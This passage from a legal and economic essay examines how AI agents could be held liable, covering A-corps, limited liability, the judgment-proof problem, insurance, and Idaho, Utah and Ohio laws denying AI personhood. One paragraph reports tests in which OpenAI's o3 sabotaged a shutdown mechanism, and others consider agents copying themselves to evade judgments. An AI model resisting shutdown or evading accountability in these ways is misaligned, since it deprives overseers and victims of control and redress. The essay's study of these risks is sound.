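An A-corp's human owners would have to disclose their identities to form it, and a later sale would take effect only once the public register recorded it. A-corps differ from Bayern's companies mainly because the latter have no owner. An A-corp would have a unique number and could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its money would come from its owners and its own earnings. Owners might welcome this because they could give an agent a budget without giving it access to their own bank accounts.

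An AI manager would hold the A-corp's master key, a secret digital code that would let it spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could also give other agents narrower permissions, for example to inspect a network without changing it or to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier could check a permission against the public register in well under a second. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permissions back to the master key and then to the owner.

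Whatever an agent did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not avoid liability by showing that an agent was acting outside its job, as an ordinary company sometimes can with an employee, because its agents would have no separate legal identity.

Thick identity would emerge from how the manager protected this key. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that shared the key with an agent pursuing something else could lose everything, so it would share full control only with agents whose goals it trusted. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act as single agents, so nobody would have to work out each copy's goals. They also expect the survivors to avoid harming people, because paying damages would leave them with less to spend on their goals.

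This proposal cleverly avoids the counting problem, but it depends on the agents caring about the A-corp's future. A manager running a delivery business for years has a lot to lose from a lawsuit, but an agent whose only task ends on Friday may have nothing to lose from a judgment two years later. The proposal's evidence is that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, and that language models change their behaviour in a simulation when the expected payoffs change. Neither finding shows how agents would respond to a distant and uncertain lawsuit.

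An agent might also care about something other than the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. At least some models therefore seem to consider whether they have other copies. If such a model had copies working safely in a second A-corp, bankrupting the first might not deter it.

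Registration would be voluntary at first, but Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require it for agents that act in public. Careful businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but money launderers might prefer them, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check beforehand whether the agent is registered. Once registration was mandatory, agents would have to present credentials and businesses would have to verify them. A business that didn't might become jointly liable for the resulting harm.

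LoPucki wanted to keep algorithms from running businesses, partly because they could move to whichever state had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could require registration of any agent that sells to its residents or rents computing power there. Registration would work less well against an agent running on its owner's computers.

### The argument for limited liability

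A-corps would have limited liability by default. In defense of this, Arbel and colleagues first argue that some liability would remain. Owners would lose their investment, courts could still pierce the veil, and anyone who ordered a wrongful act, or who carelessly or deliberately created a harmful AI system, would be liable for it. They want courts to develop these rules "aggressively" because new entities would be so easy to set up. They think making the owner pay for harm that no human could practically have prevented would deter nobody and might seem unfair.

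These rules are less reassuring than they look, because courts rarely pierce the veil to reach an owner who leaves every decision to an AI manager. The point about deterrence is also too narrow, because an owner who expects to pay even for accidents that care could not prevent might buy insurance, run fewer agents or choose a safer business. Even if the owner changes nothing, someone has to bear the loss, and it is not obvious why that should be the victim.

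The second argument is that limited liability would reward people for registering their agents instead of releasing them anonymously. This is sensible while registration is voluntary, but the reward is harder to justify once registration is compulsory. States require drivers to register their cars, for example, without offering them limited liability in return.

If experience shows that owners should bear more liability, Arbel and colleagues would accept wider veil piercing, a stronger version of the rule that makes employers liable for their employees, or, as a last resort, unlimited liability. None of these changes would affect the register or the keys, so a legislature could adopt the identification system and make owners fully liable from the start.

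A bigger gap is that the proposal sets no minimum capital or insurance. Compulsory registration would let accident victims identify whom to sue, but the A-corp might have no money to pay them.

### A cold store's claim against an A-corp

Helen owns an A-corp that improves customers' internet connections. It has $40,000 in the bank and $10,000 of prepaid computing power, and last month it paid her a dividend of $60,000. While working for a customer, one of its agents finds a device on a neighbouring network, logs in with the factory password and changes the settings. The device controls the temperature of a food wholesaler's cold store, and $400,000 of food spoils over a weekend.

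The wholesaler first has to find out who did it. The device's log contains a network address but no A-corp credential, because the agent needed only a password. But the computing company that rented servers to the agent would have checked the agent's credentials, and a court could order it to disclose the A-corp's number. The wholesaler could then use the register to trace the number to Helen. If the computing company had skipped the check, the wholesaler might be able to sue that company too, and the company probably has more money than the A-corp.

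A second problem is that agents could avoid creating liability for accidents by leaving the A-corp's digital certificate off their harmful acts. Under the proposal, every act of an A-corp must carry this certificate, and without it the A-corp has legally "done nothing". The rule is good for contracts, because a supplier can refuse to deal until it sees the certificate, but bad for accidents. A court would need to treat the agent's act as the A-corp's whenever the agent was doing the A-corp's work. Arbel and colleagues probably intend this result, but a statute should state it.

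The wholesaler then sues the A-corp, which cannot argue that the agent exceeded its instructions. The wholesaler is better off than it would be today, because the law does not currently treat AI agents as capable of carelessness and it would have to prove that Helen herself was careless. If the agent's conduct counts as the A-corp's, the wholesaler only has to show that guessing a stranger's password was careless. It wins and collects $50,000. Seizing the computing power may also stop the agents from working.

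The wholesaler turns to Helen for the remaining $350,000. It might recover the $60,000 dividend if the payment left the A-corp with unreasonably little for its business. If Helen deployed the agent without restricting it to customers' own devices, she may be liable for the full shortfall because of her own carelessness. The agent's developer could also be liable if proper testing would have revealed that it guessed passwords. But if Helen and the developer both took reasonable care, the wholesaler collects at most $110,000 and loses $290,000.

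The fallbacks would change this result. With unlimited liability, Helen would owe the whole $350,000 no matter how careful she had been. The employer rule would make her liable as if the agent were her employee, because the agent caused the damage while doing the job she set it up to do.

### Three other designs

Three other recent papers differ on whom a victim could sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personality as a set of rights and duties that a society can adapt to each kind of agent. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) asks whether advanced AI systems should have the legal status of companies or one closer to that of human beings. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would not make AI systems parties to lawsuits, and would use evidence about how they work to identify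 the people at fault.

| Design | Who is the defendant? | Whose assets pay? | Who else could be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp (Arbel and colleagues) | The A-corp | The A-corp's | Owners and developers at fault; owners if a court pierces the veil |
| Tailored personality (Leibo and colleagues) | The agent, especially if it has no known owner | The agent's registered capital or insurance | Any owner or operator the claimant can find |
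| Legal identity (Alexander and colleagues) | The AI system, if advanced enough | The system's own | Probably only people who were themselves at fault |
| Operational agency (Mukherjee and Chang) | Developers, deployers and users | Their own | Everyone whose fault contributed to the harm |

### Arresting an agent like a ship

The hardest case for Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They look to maritime law for a solution. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software.

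Alexander and colleagues dispute that such lawsuits make a ship a person. An American case from 1828 named 422 casks of wine as the defendant, but the court did not hold the wine responsible. Suing an object gives a court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown. This account seems right, and it suggests that a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money without giving the agent legal personality. Leibo and colleagues might not object, since they care less about what a person really is than about having something to penalise.

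A more practical weakness of the comparison is that software anyone can copy may be worth nothing at auction, whereas someone who seizes a $20 million ship can sell it. The victim may therefore depend on whatever money the agent has.

Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, which they call a "digital peculium". In Roman law, a *peculium* was a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, and it normally capped what the owner owed the slave's creditors. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the owner owed the full amount if the slave had acted on his direct orders. A modern version would protect the cold store better than an A-corp with no minimum capital, as long as the required sum was large enough. But if it also capped the owner's liability at that sum, it would be a liability shield for any larger loss.

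An agent might also escape a judgment by copying itself and starting again under a new name, much as some business owners abandon an indebted company and open another. To prevent this, Leibo and colleagues would give each agent a permanent identity and record which agent created which. Registrars might require a deposit that the agent would lose if it broke the rules, and might put new agents from a penalised operator on probation. AI model suppliers would refuse to serve agents without valid credentials. Refusing service could work well for agents that depend on a commercial model, but an agent running on its own copy of an open model would not need the supplier's permission.

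Leibo and colleagues think a simpler rule, requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, would fail too often because sponsors die, hide or argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. Blycha and colleagues would instead exclude agents without an accountable owner. Such agents could not register, and a registered agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired. Every system in the scheme would then reject it.

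Excluding ownerless agents seems safer for strangers because it stops most of these agents from doing further business. But it would also shut out agents that might still be useful, such as one that people trusted to settle disputes before its owner died. Naming a replacement owner in advance would keep some of these agents in service. Neither approach compensates someone harmed by an ownerless agent that has no money.

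### Persons like companies and persons like people

Alexander and colleagues are concerned with whether the law makes sense as a whole. Wherever the question has been decided, the law treats AI systems as objects, and it traces harm by an object back to a person, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal. They think treating AI systems this way will become difficult to sustain as the systems grow more autonomous, for example when someone tries to leave an inheritance to a companion robot.

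Their alternative for sufficiently advanced systems depends on a distinction between two kinds of legal person. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as companies, to organise relationships between people, and it can abolish these fictional persons. "Non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, exist whether or not any law says so, and the law merely recognises them. Recognition as a non-fictional person, which international law calls "legal identity", brings basic rights such as due process and freedom from slavery.

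The choice would matter a great deal to a victim. If an AI system had legal identity and the rights that come with it, nobody could own it. The cold store would have to sue the system itself, as it would sue an adult human, and collect from the system's own assets. The developer might be liable for building it carelessly, but there would be no owner to reach by piercing the veil. Legal identity would shield creators from losses that were nobody's fault even more completely than the A-corp would, though that is not its purpose.

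The best reply is that legal identity would be only for advanced systems that someone can tell apart, which would exclude most of today's agents. But this brings back the problem of the seventeen copies. Leibo and colleagues also object that basing personhood on an AI system's inner nature forces an all-or-nothing choice, when the law could instead give the system only a few specific duties.

An earlier proposal, Nadia Banteka's *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), uses a sliding scale that would make legal personality harder to obtain as AI systems become more autonomous, because it treats greater autonomy as a reason for more caution. Mukherjee and Chang cite her work for the conclusion that current AI systems do not qualify as legal persons under any principled test.

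The scale makes sense as a protection against liability shields. The more autonomous a system is, the harder it is to prove that a human was at fault, and the more a victim loses if the law also lets the system's creators transfer their liability to it. The law can still give victims of highly autonomous systems a defendant by making the deployer strictly liable, which answers the objection that these victims most need somebody to sue.

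### Looking through the AI to the people behind it

Mukherjee and Chang reject legal personality for AI because it could let developers and deployers deflect blame. They acknowledge that an AI system's autonomy already protects them to some extent, since a user can point to harmless instructions and a developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool. They propose a "permeable legal fiction", in which a court would analyse the AI system as if it had purposes, foresight and standards of care, but only to work out what its developers and users had intended, foreseen or neglected.

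The court would treat the goals that the developer built into the system as evidence of intent, the system's ability to predict harm as evidence of what the developer should have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care. The court would then draw a diagram connecting the people, companies and AI agents involved, and judge how much each connection contributed to the harm.

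In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The developer's documents show that it rewarded fast data collection more than legal compliance. The developer's tests had found that the system tended to infringe copyright, and the system's logs contain warnings that it overrode. On these facts, most of the responsibility falls on the developer and little on the user. If the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, the user would bear a large share too, and the developer might still be liable for making this so easy.

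The design of a system can matter more than anyone's instructions. In October 2023, for example, a self-driving car operated by Cruise was in a collision that left a pedestrian trapped beneath the car. The software failed to recognise this and pulled the car over, as it was designed to do after a collision, dragging the pedestrian along. There was no driver to blame, but investigators could establish what the software had detected and why the car moved.

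Claimants can recover money from the users of software that is not a legal person. Tenants accused American landlords of using RealPage's pricing software to keep rents high, and in November 2025 a court gave preliminary approval to settlements under which 27 defendants would pay $141.8 million. The tenants relied on ordinary competition law, and the people who had benefited from the software were easy to identify and could afford to pay.

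The main objection to the method is that nobody is held at fault when a harm was truly unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang accept this to protect careful developers. They keep the exception narrow by treating developers as knowing whatever reasonable testing or the system's own warnings would have revealed. Developers might then build systems that record fewer warnings, although the testing requirement should make this less useful.

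The method could also be expensive. A victim might need the developer's design documents, months of logs and an expert to explain them, which would make little sense for a claim as small as Jake Moffatt's C$812 against Air Canada. Suing a registered A-corp would probably be cheaper, since the victim would not have to investigate the agent's design.

A legislature could combine the two. The cold store could then identify the agent from the A-corp's records and use the evidence about the agent's design to bring a claim against Helen or the developer. It might recover the full $400,000 if either had been careless, but would still be $290,000 short if both had taken reasonable care.

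## An economic model of AI entities with limited liability

Whether an owner like Helen takes reasonable care depends partly on how much she can lose. Economists call people "judgment-proof" when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, so an undercapitalised company is judgment-proof against any large claim. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard model of how judgment-proof parties behave. It suggests that limited liability leaves some victims unpaid and also leads owners with little to lose to prevent fewer accidents.

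### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose an owner who is strictly liable for accidents is deciding how much to spend on preventing one. If she cares only about her average cost, she minimises

x + p(x) · min(A, H)

where:

- x is the cost of care.
- p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as she spends more on care.
- A is the value of the assets she can lose. If she has limited liability, only the entity's assets count.
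- H is the harm an accident would cause.
- min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H, which is the most the victim can collect.

The total cost, including the victim's, is x + p(x) · H. The two formulas are the same if the entity can pay for the accident. If it cannot, the owner ignores any harm above A. She stops spending on care when another dollar would cut her expected payment by less than a dollar, even if it would prevent several dollars of expected harm. If p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident for each extra dollar of care, she stops where −p′(x) · A = 1, while the efficient level of care is where −p′(x) · H = 1. If A is small enough, she spends nothing.

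In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%. This would prevent $4,000 of expected harm, so the precaution is worth the money. But it would reduce her own expected loss by only $1,200 (4% of $30,000), so she would not take it.

The owner would behave better under a negligence rule. If the precaution counted as reasonable care, taking it would free her from liability and save her 10% of $30,000, or $3,000. An owner with only $15,000 would still not take it, because she would save only $1,500. The rule also lets careful owners run too many risky activities, because they don't pay for the accidents that still happen.

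The model has some empirical support. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, reviews the evidence in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) and reports that studies of environmental harm found strong signs of the effect.

### Splitting one firm into a hundred

In Shavell's model, the owner's assets are fixed, but an owner who can set up companies cheaply can choose how much to put at risk in each activity.

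A hypothetical firm has $10 million and uses AI agents to carry out 100 tasks a year. Each task independently has a 1% chance of causing a stranger $5 million of harm. A $10,000 precaution would remove the risk from one task. Taking it on all 100 tasks would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm.

As a single entity, the firm can pay in full for up to two accidents a year. The chance of three or more is about 8%, and in that case some victims may not be fully compensated. The firm still takes the precautions, because without them it would expect to pay about $4.5 million a year.

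Now suppose the owner moves each task into a separate entity with $100,000. The total is still $10 million, but each entity can pay only 2% of the cost of an accident. The owner's expected loss on a task is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000, so the $10,000 precaution no longer saves her money. She saves $1 million on precautions and expects to lose $100,000 in damages, leaving her $900,000 better off. The expected uncompensated harm to strangers is $4.9 million.

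Splitting also makes some harmful tasks profitable. A task that earns $5,000 is not worth doing in this example, because the precaution costs $10,000 and the expected harm without it is $50,000. The owner of a $100,000 entity would still do the task without the precaution and expect to keep $4,000.

In *Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities make this problem worse because they cost almost nothing to create. Solum (2026) reproduces the main steps of the argument in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. The owner in *Walkovszky* apparently had ten companies for twenty taxis, and each taxi still needed a driver. In 2018, a company could cost $70. At that price, an owner could register 100 companies for $7,000 and have copies of one AI agent run them all.

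Zucca adds that even entities combining a few units of activity keep most of the liability shield. The same happens in the invented example if the owner groups the tasks:

| Tasks per entity | Assets per entity | Share of one accident it can pay | Owner's expected saving per task from the precautions | Worth $10,000 to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 2% | $1,000 | No |
| 5 | $500,000 | 10% | $4,901 | No |
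| 10 | $1 million | 20% | $9,562 | No |
| 20 | $2 million | 40% | $18,209 | Yes |
| 100 | $10 million | 100% | $44,910 | Yes |

A capital requirement for each entity may not help. Suppose the law makes every entity hold capital equal to twice its expected annual harm. The single firm would need $10 million, and each of the 100 small entities would need $100,000. All would comply, but the small ones would still skip the precaution.

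A flat minimum of $5 million in assets per entity would make the owner take care, but it would also shut out small firms that do useful work. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could pay $100,000 for the risk and would have been reasonably careful.

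### One defect in every entity

The accidents considered so far have been independent. But many AI entities may run on the same underlying model, and Zucca points out that a single defect could then cause harm through all of them at once.

Suppose there is also a 0.4% chance each year that a defect in the model makes all 100 tasks fail together, causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, and the chance of at least one failure in ten years is about 4%. Merging the 100 entities back into one firm would not help much, because the firm's $10 million would cover only 2% of the harm.

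The deployer has little reason to prevent this failure, since its expected loss is only $40,000 a year, and the deployer probably could not repair the model. The developer could repair it, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans such as mortgages and sells investors the right to the repayments. Investors with junior claims take the first losses, and those with senior claims lose money only when the junior claims are exhausted. Here, the developer is the bank that made the loans, and the victims hold the senior claims. The deployers' capital presumably acts as the junior claim. It absorbs the first $10 million of the shared failure, and the victims bear the other $490 million. Investors can examine the loans and offer less for risky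 ones, but the victims had no chance to negotiate a price for the risk they bear.

A bank that sells all its loans has less reason to check whether the borrowers can repay, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. A developer that had to bear 5% of the $490 million would expect to lose $98,000 a year, so it would not spend $500,000 a year on testing that removed the defect, even though the testing would prevent $2 million of expected harm. If it bore the whole $490 million, it would expect to lose $1.96 million and would pay for the testing.

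Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody else can observe its safety work. The two amounts probably differ because deployers would pay more for a model they knew to be safer, which would reward the developer for protecting the deployers' own $10 million. If deployers cannot tell which models are safer, the developer gets no such reward through the price. As he acknowledges, the 5% rule has a different purpose, so it shows how far his proposal goes beyond existing practice but is not a precedent for it.

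### Capital rules that leave out rare failures

A developer can pay for a disaster only if it has the money. The standard rule in insurance regulation requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but about one in 200. Zucca warns that such a rule can leave developers with almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

If a developer's only large risk is a $500 million failure with an annual probability of 0.4%, it loses nothing in 99.6% of years. It therefore meets the 99.5% standard without holding any capital against the failure. If the probability were 0.6%, it would need to hold the full $500 million.

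The developer therefore has a strong reason to reduce a 0.6% risk to just under 0.5%. Reducing it further, from 0.4% to 0.1%, would prevent another $1.5 million of expected harm a year but would not change the capital requirement. A developer that holds no capital for the failure may also have little to lose if it happens.

A rule could instead charge developers an annual fee equal to the expected harm. Cutting the probability of failure from 0.4% to 0.1% would then save the developer $1.5 million a year. Trout has proposed that the government do something similar for disasters too large for private insurers, charging premiums based on risk and spending some of the money on safety. Such charges are difficult to set because someone has to estimate the probability of a failure that may never have happened.

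### Zucca's three conditions

Zucca does not reject limited liability for AI entities. He thinks it is compatible with efficient care on three conditions:

- The law adds together the liability of all the entities that one person or group controls.
- Developers pay when a defect in their model does harm, and keep enough capital to do so.
- Lawmakers assess capital rules partly by how they affect behaviour, and not only by whether firms stay solvent.

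In the example, holding the 100 entities liable as a group would let someone harmed by one of them collect the full $5 million from the group's $10 million. The owner would then gain nothing by splitting the firm and would take the precautions again. Holding the developer liable would address the shared defect, which group liability cannot fix.

Developers could also try to split themselves up, for example by putting each model in a subsidiary with little money, so the law would have to add up liability across a developer's companies too. Even then, liability would do little if the developer of a freely downloadable model were a small research group or a company in a country where victims could not enforce a judgment.

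The largest developers could pay for very serious accidents. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial liability cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a judgment of that size, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from investors. Some of these finances have probably changed a lot since then, but the contrast suggests that capital rules matter most for smaller developers, while the main question for the largest is whether the law makes them liable at all.

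### Detecting common control

An owner who wants to avoid having her entities counted together can hide the connection between them. She might pay 100 strangers to be the registered owners and collect the profits herself through contracts for software or advice. A court would then have to decide whether those contracts gave her control.

AI makes control harder to define. If 100 unrelated shopkeepers use the same commercial model, none of them controls the others, and it would be unfair to make one pay for another's accident. If one person gives 100 copies of an agent the same goal, the case for counting the copies together is much stronger. Some cases will fall in between, such as a consultant who sets up similar agents for 100 clients and takes a share of each client's profits.

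A register of real owners would help. An Argentine bill, the Chamber of Deputies' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, lists in its summary both automated companies and the identification of their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from them. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, recommend registering AI systems, keeping them under human control and making their decisions readable in court, so that the systems cannot serve as a liability shield. Readable decisions could show that 100 supposedly separate entities took orders from the same person, which ownership records alone might miss.

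Another approach is to give each entity a human guarantor. A proposal from Argentina's government would create companies run by AI agents, with or without human shareholders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that the most autonomous kind would still need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If one person were the promoter of 100 companies, splitting a business among them would not protect her from those obligations. But an accident three years later might fall outside them, and a promoter with only $20,000 could add no more than that to what a victim could collect.

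*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) proposes a broader rule for agents that support themselves. Courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, and people who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it would remain liable for any remaining damages, especially if they had left out required safeguards. A victim could sue whoever received the profits without proving that they controlled the agent. The rule would need limits, though, because a customer who got a cheap delivery might otherwise count as someone who benefited.

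### Whether insurers could do the work

Unlike a capital requirement, compulsory insurance removes the gain from splitting a firm without anyone having to find out who controls what. Suppose every task must carry $5 million of cover. An insurer that charges only for expected losses would charge $50,000 for a task without the precaution and nothing for a task with it. Policies for 100 small entities would cost the same in total as one policy for the whole firm. The owner would spend $10,000 on the precaution to avoid the $50,000 premium.

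The law would have to make this insurance compulsory. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses she would never have borne herself. For an entity with $100,000 facing $5 million of harm, the proportion is 98%.

The method also depends on the insurer being able to tell which tasks have the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge everyone the same premium, and the owner saves nothing by taking care. Insurance could then lead to less care than having no insurance. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $200 million and a $1 billion policy. It might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

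*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two remedies and notes that either can exclude people with few assets from useful activities. Insurance is probably easier on small firms, since paying an annual premium of $50,000 takes much less money than keeping $5 million in the bank. An insurer could easily check whether a delivery robot has a speed limit, but it would be much harder to check whether a developer tested its model properly for a failure nobody has seen.

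Insurers have a mixed record of making their customers safer. Trout gives the example of American car insurers, which funded a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged superficial compliance.

Existing insurance policies leave large gaps. Trout says they almost certainly exclude losses from failures of critical infrastructure, and more of them now exclude AI. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue. If a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits under a $5 million limit, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. A shared model defect could likewise count as a single error.

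The insurer may also be unable to pay. Suppose it covers all 100 tasks, which have independent accidents and a 0.4% chance of a shared failure. Under a 99.5% solvency rule, leaving premiums aside, it would need about $25 million, enough for five accidents. In a shared failure, it could pay only 5% of the $500 million in losses, so compulsory insurance would still leave most of the harm uncompensated.

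Trout proposes a specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the major developers, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Because a disaster at one developer would cost the others money, they would have a reason to check one another's safety work. He would make this cover compulsory and would not let a developer insure itself through an insurer that it alone owns. His employer might benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but the proposal fits the problem of shared defects better than separate policies for thousands of small entities.

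### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the owner can lose only the entity's money. In practice, a court might hold her personally liable, because refusing to spend $10,000 to prevent $50,000 of expected harm looks like negligence. Her house and savings would then count toward A, giving her a reason to take care. This works less well if an AI agent made the decision and nobody can show that she was careless in choosing or supervising it.

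The formula also includes only what the entity owns today. If each small entity had loyal customers worth $2 million in future profits, the owner would expect to lose $21,000 on each task and would take the precaution. But those future profits give the owner no reason to take it if the owner can quickly move the customers to a new entity.

A-corps would have the same problem. An AI manager might avoid causing harm to protect the A-corp's money, as Arbel and colleagues expect, but if the A-corp had only $100,000, the manager would make the same calculation as a human owner.

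Shavell's model treats care as effort, which does not use up the owner's assets. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, examines how the results depend on this assumption. If care costs money, the owner has less left to lose in an accident, which makes care effectively cheaper for her. The effect is tiny when accidents are rare. If the $10,000 precaution only halved the 1% risk, its effective cost to the owner of a $100,000 entity would fall by $50.

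Owners who dislike risk may take more care than the formula predicts, or buy insurance voluntarily if they have enough to lose. Owners may also take less care than it predicts, because the formula assumes that every victim finds the right entity and wins their claim. If only half did, the owner's expected loss on each task would fall from $1,000 to $500.

### The cost to useful deployment

The usual reply to proposals like Zucca's is that full liability would discourage people from using AI agents for valuable work. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that human sponsors who bear full liability will keep tight control of their agents and limit what the agents can achieve. It recommends starting with sponsor liability and gradually moving to insurance and to cryptocurrency deposits that an agent would lose if it caused damage.

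Some of this discouragement is desirable. Under full liability, the owner in the example would rightly give up the task that earns $5,000, because it costs more than it is worth. She would still do a task that earns $20,000, since the precaution costs only $10,000. A deposit would give her the right incentive only if it were large enough. A $100,000 deposit would cover only 2% of a $5 million harm, the same share as before.

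The reply is more convincing when other people receive most of the benefit. Suppose a task earns its owner $8,000 and is worth another $30,000 to the public, perhaps because it finds faults in software that many people use for free. With the precaution, the task is worth $28,000 more than it costs, but the owner would lose $2,000 and so would refuse it. Under limited liability, the owner would do the task but skip the precaution, exposing strangers to $50,000 of expected harm. With a $3,000 subsidy instead of limited liability, the owner would do the task safely.

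Uncertainty is a more serious problem because insurers that cannot estimate the risk of a new kind of agent may charge several times the expected harm or refuse to cover it. A careful firm might then have to abandon a useful product. The government could share the largest losses until insurers had more experience, while leaving the firm liable for enough that it still had a financial reason to take precautions. Taxpayers would bear some of the risk, but victims would not have to bear it alone.

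## Laws and bills that deny AI legal personality

In the United States, Idaho and Utah have prohibited AI systems from becoming legal persons, and legislators in Ohio and Kentucky have proposed similar bans. Capital rules and compulsory insurance, by contrast, would let AI entities exist and are meant to make them pay for the harm they do. The European Union dropped the idea of electronic persons but did not ban them.

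People tend to call all of these measures bans on AI personhood, but they draw on four separate rules:

- An AI system is not a legal person.
- An AI system may not own property or manage a company.
- People and companies remain liable for what their AI systems do.
- Owners cannot escape liability by putting an AI system in an undercapitalised company.

A legislature can adopt any of these without the others, and only the last targets the liability shield that an ordinary company already provides.

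### Idaho and Utah

Idaho passed the first ban on AI legal personality in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces it to a bill by Tammy Nichols, a state representative who warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. At the first hearing, she said groups were using personhood to keep people from exploiting natural resources.

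Under the one-sentence rule, environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood ...". Nichols's first draft had "animals" instead of "nonhuman animals", which, read literally, would have included humans. Companies are not on the list, so they remain legal persons. The rule does not set out who pays when something on the list does harm. The wording "in the state of Idaho" also leaves open how an Idaho court should treat an AI system that another state or country has made a legal person.

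Utah's 2024 law addresses that last point by providing that a governmental entity may neither "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" an AI system. Liebman reads both states' laws as binding courts as well as agencies and lawmakers. Utah's list of things denied personhood is longer, and *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that it includes atmospheric gases and the weather. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, said his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but companies are still legal persons in Utah too.

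A 2023 North Dakota bill would have gone much further, denying personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as AI, but legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person". Liebman therefore counted only two true bans in April 2026. Hoel and Aguirre counted four or more in November, perhaps because they included newer laws or laws like North Dakota's.

Idaho and Utah banned legal personality for AI when almost no country had recognised it. The only exception Liebman found was Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, which was probably a publicity stunt.

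### Ohio House Bill 469

Ohio's bill is much more ambitious. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to make clear that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would add twelve sections to the state's code:

- Section 1357.01 defines AI broadly enough to include software that follows fixed rules. The "owner" of an AI system is any person or company that "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority" over it, so one system can have several owners.
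- Section 1357.02 declares AI systems nonsentient and denies them any form of legal personhood. Section 1357.03 bars them from marrying.
- Section 1357.04 bars them from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and makes any such appointment void.
- Section 1357.05 bars them from owning or controlling property. Whatever an AI system earns or manages belongs to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. There is no rule for choosing between three different firms.
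- Section 1357.06 makes the owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI responsible for any harm it causes, including through misuse. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect caused the harm.
- Section 1357.07 requires owners to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Failure to do so may count as negligence.
- Section 1357.08 makes any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable void.
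- Sections 1357.09, 1357.10 and 1357.12 require safety mechanisms and reports of serious incidents. Calling a system "aligned" does not by itself reduce anyone's liability.
- Section 1357.11 limits when a claimant can pierce the corporate veil to reach a parent company or other "key stakeholders".

Section 1357.06 does not mention fault, which suggests that even a careful owner would have to pay. But if owners were liable for everything, there would be little need for section 1357.07 to treat poor supervision as possible negligence. A court could read the two sections either way.

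None of the liability rules needs the declaration that AI is nonsentient. Companies are not sentient either, and courts hold them liable every day.

### Where the bills stand

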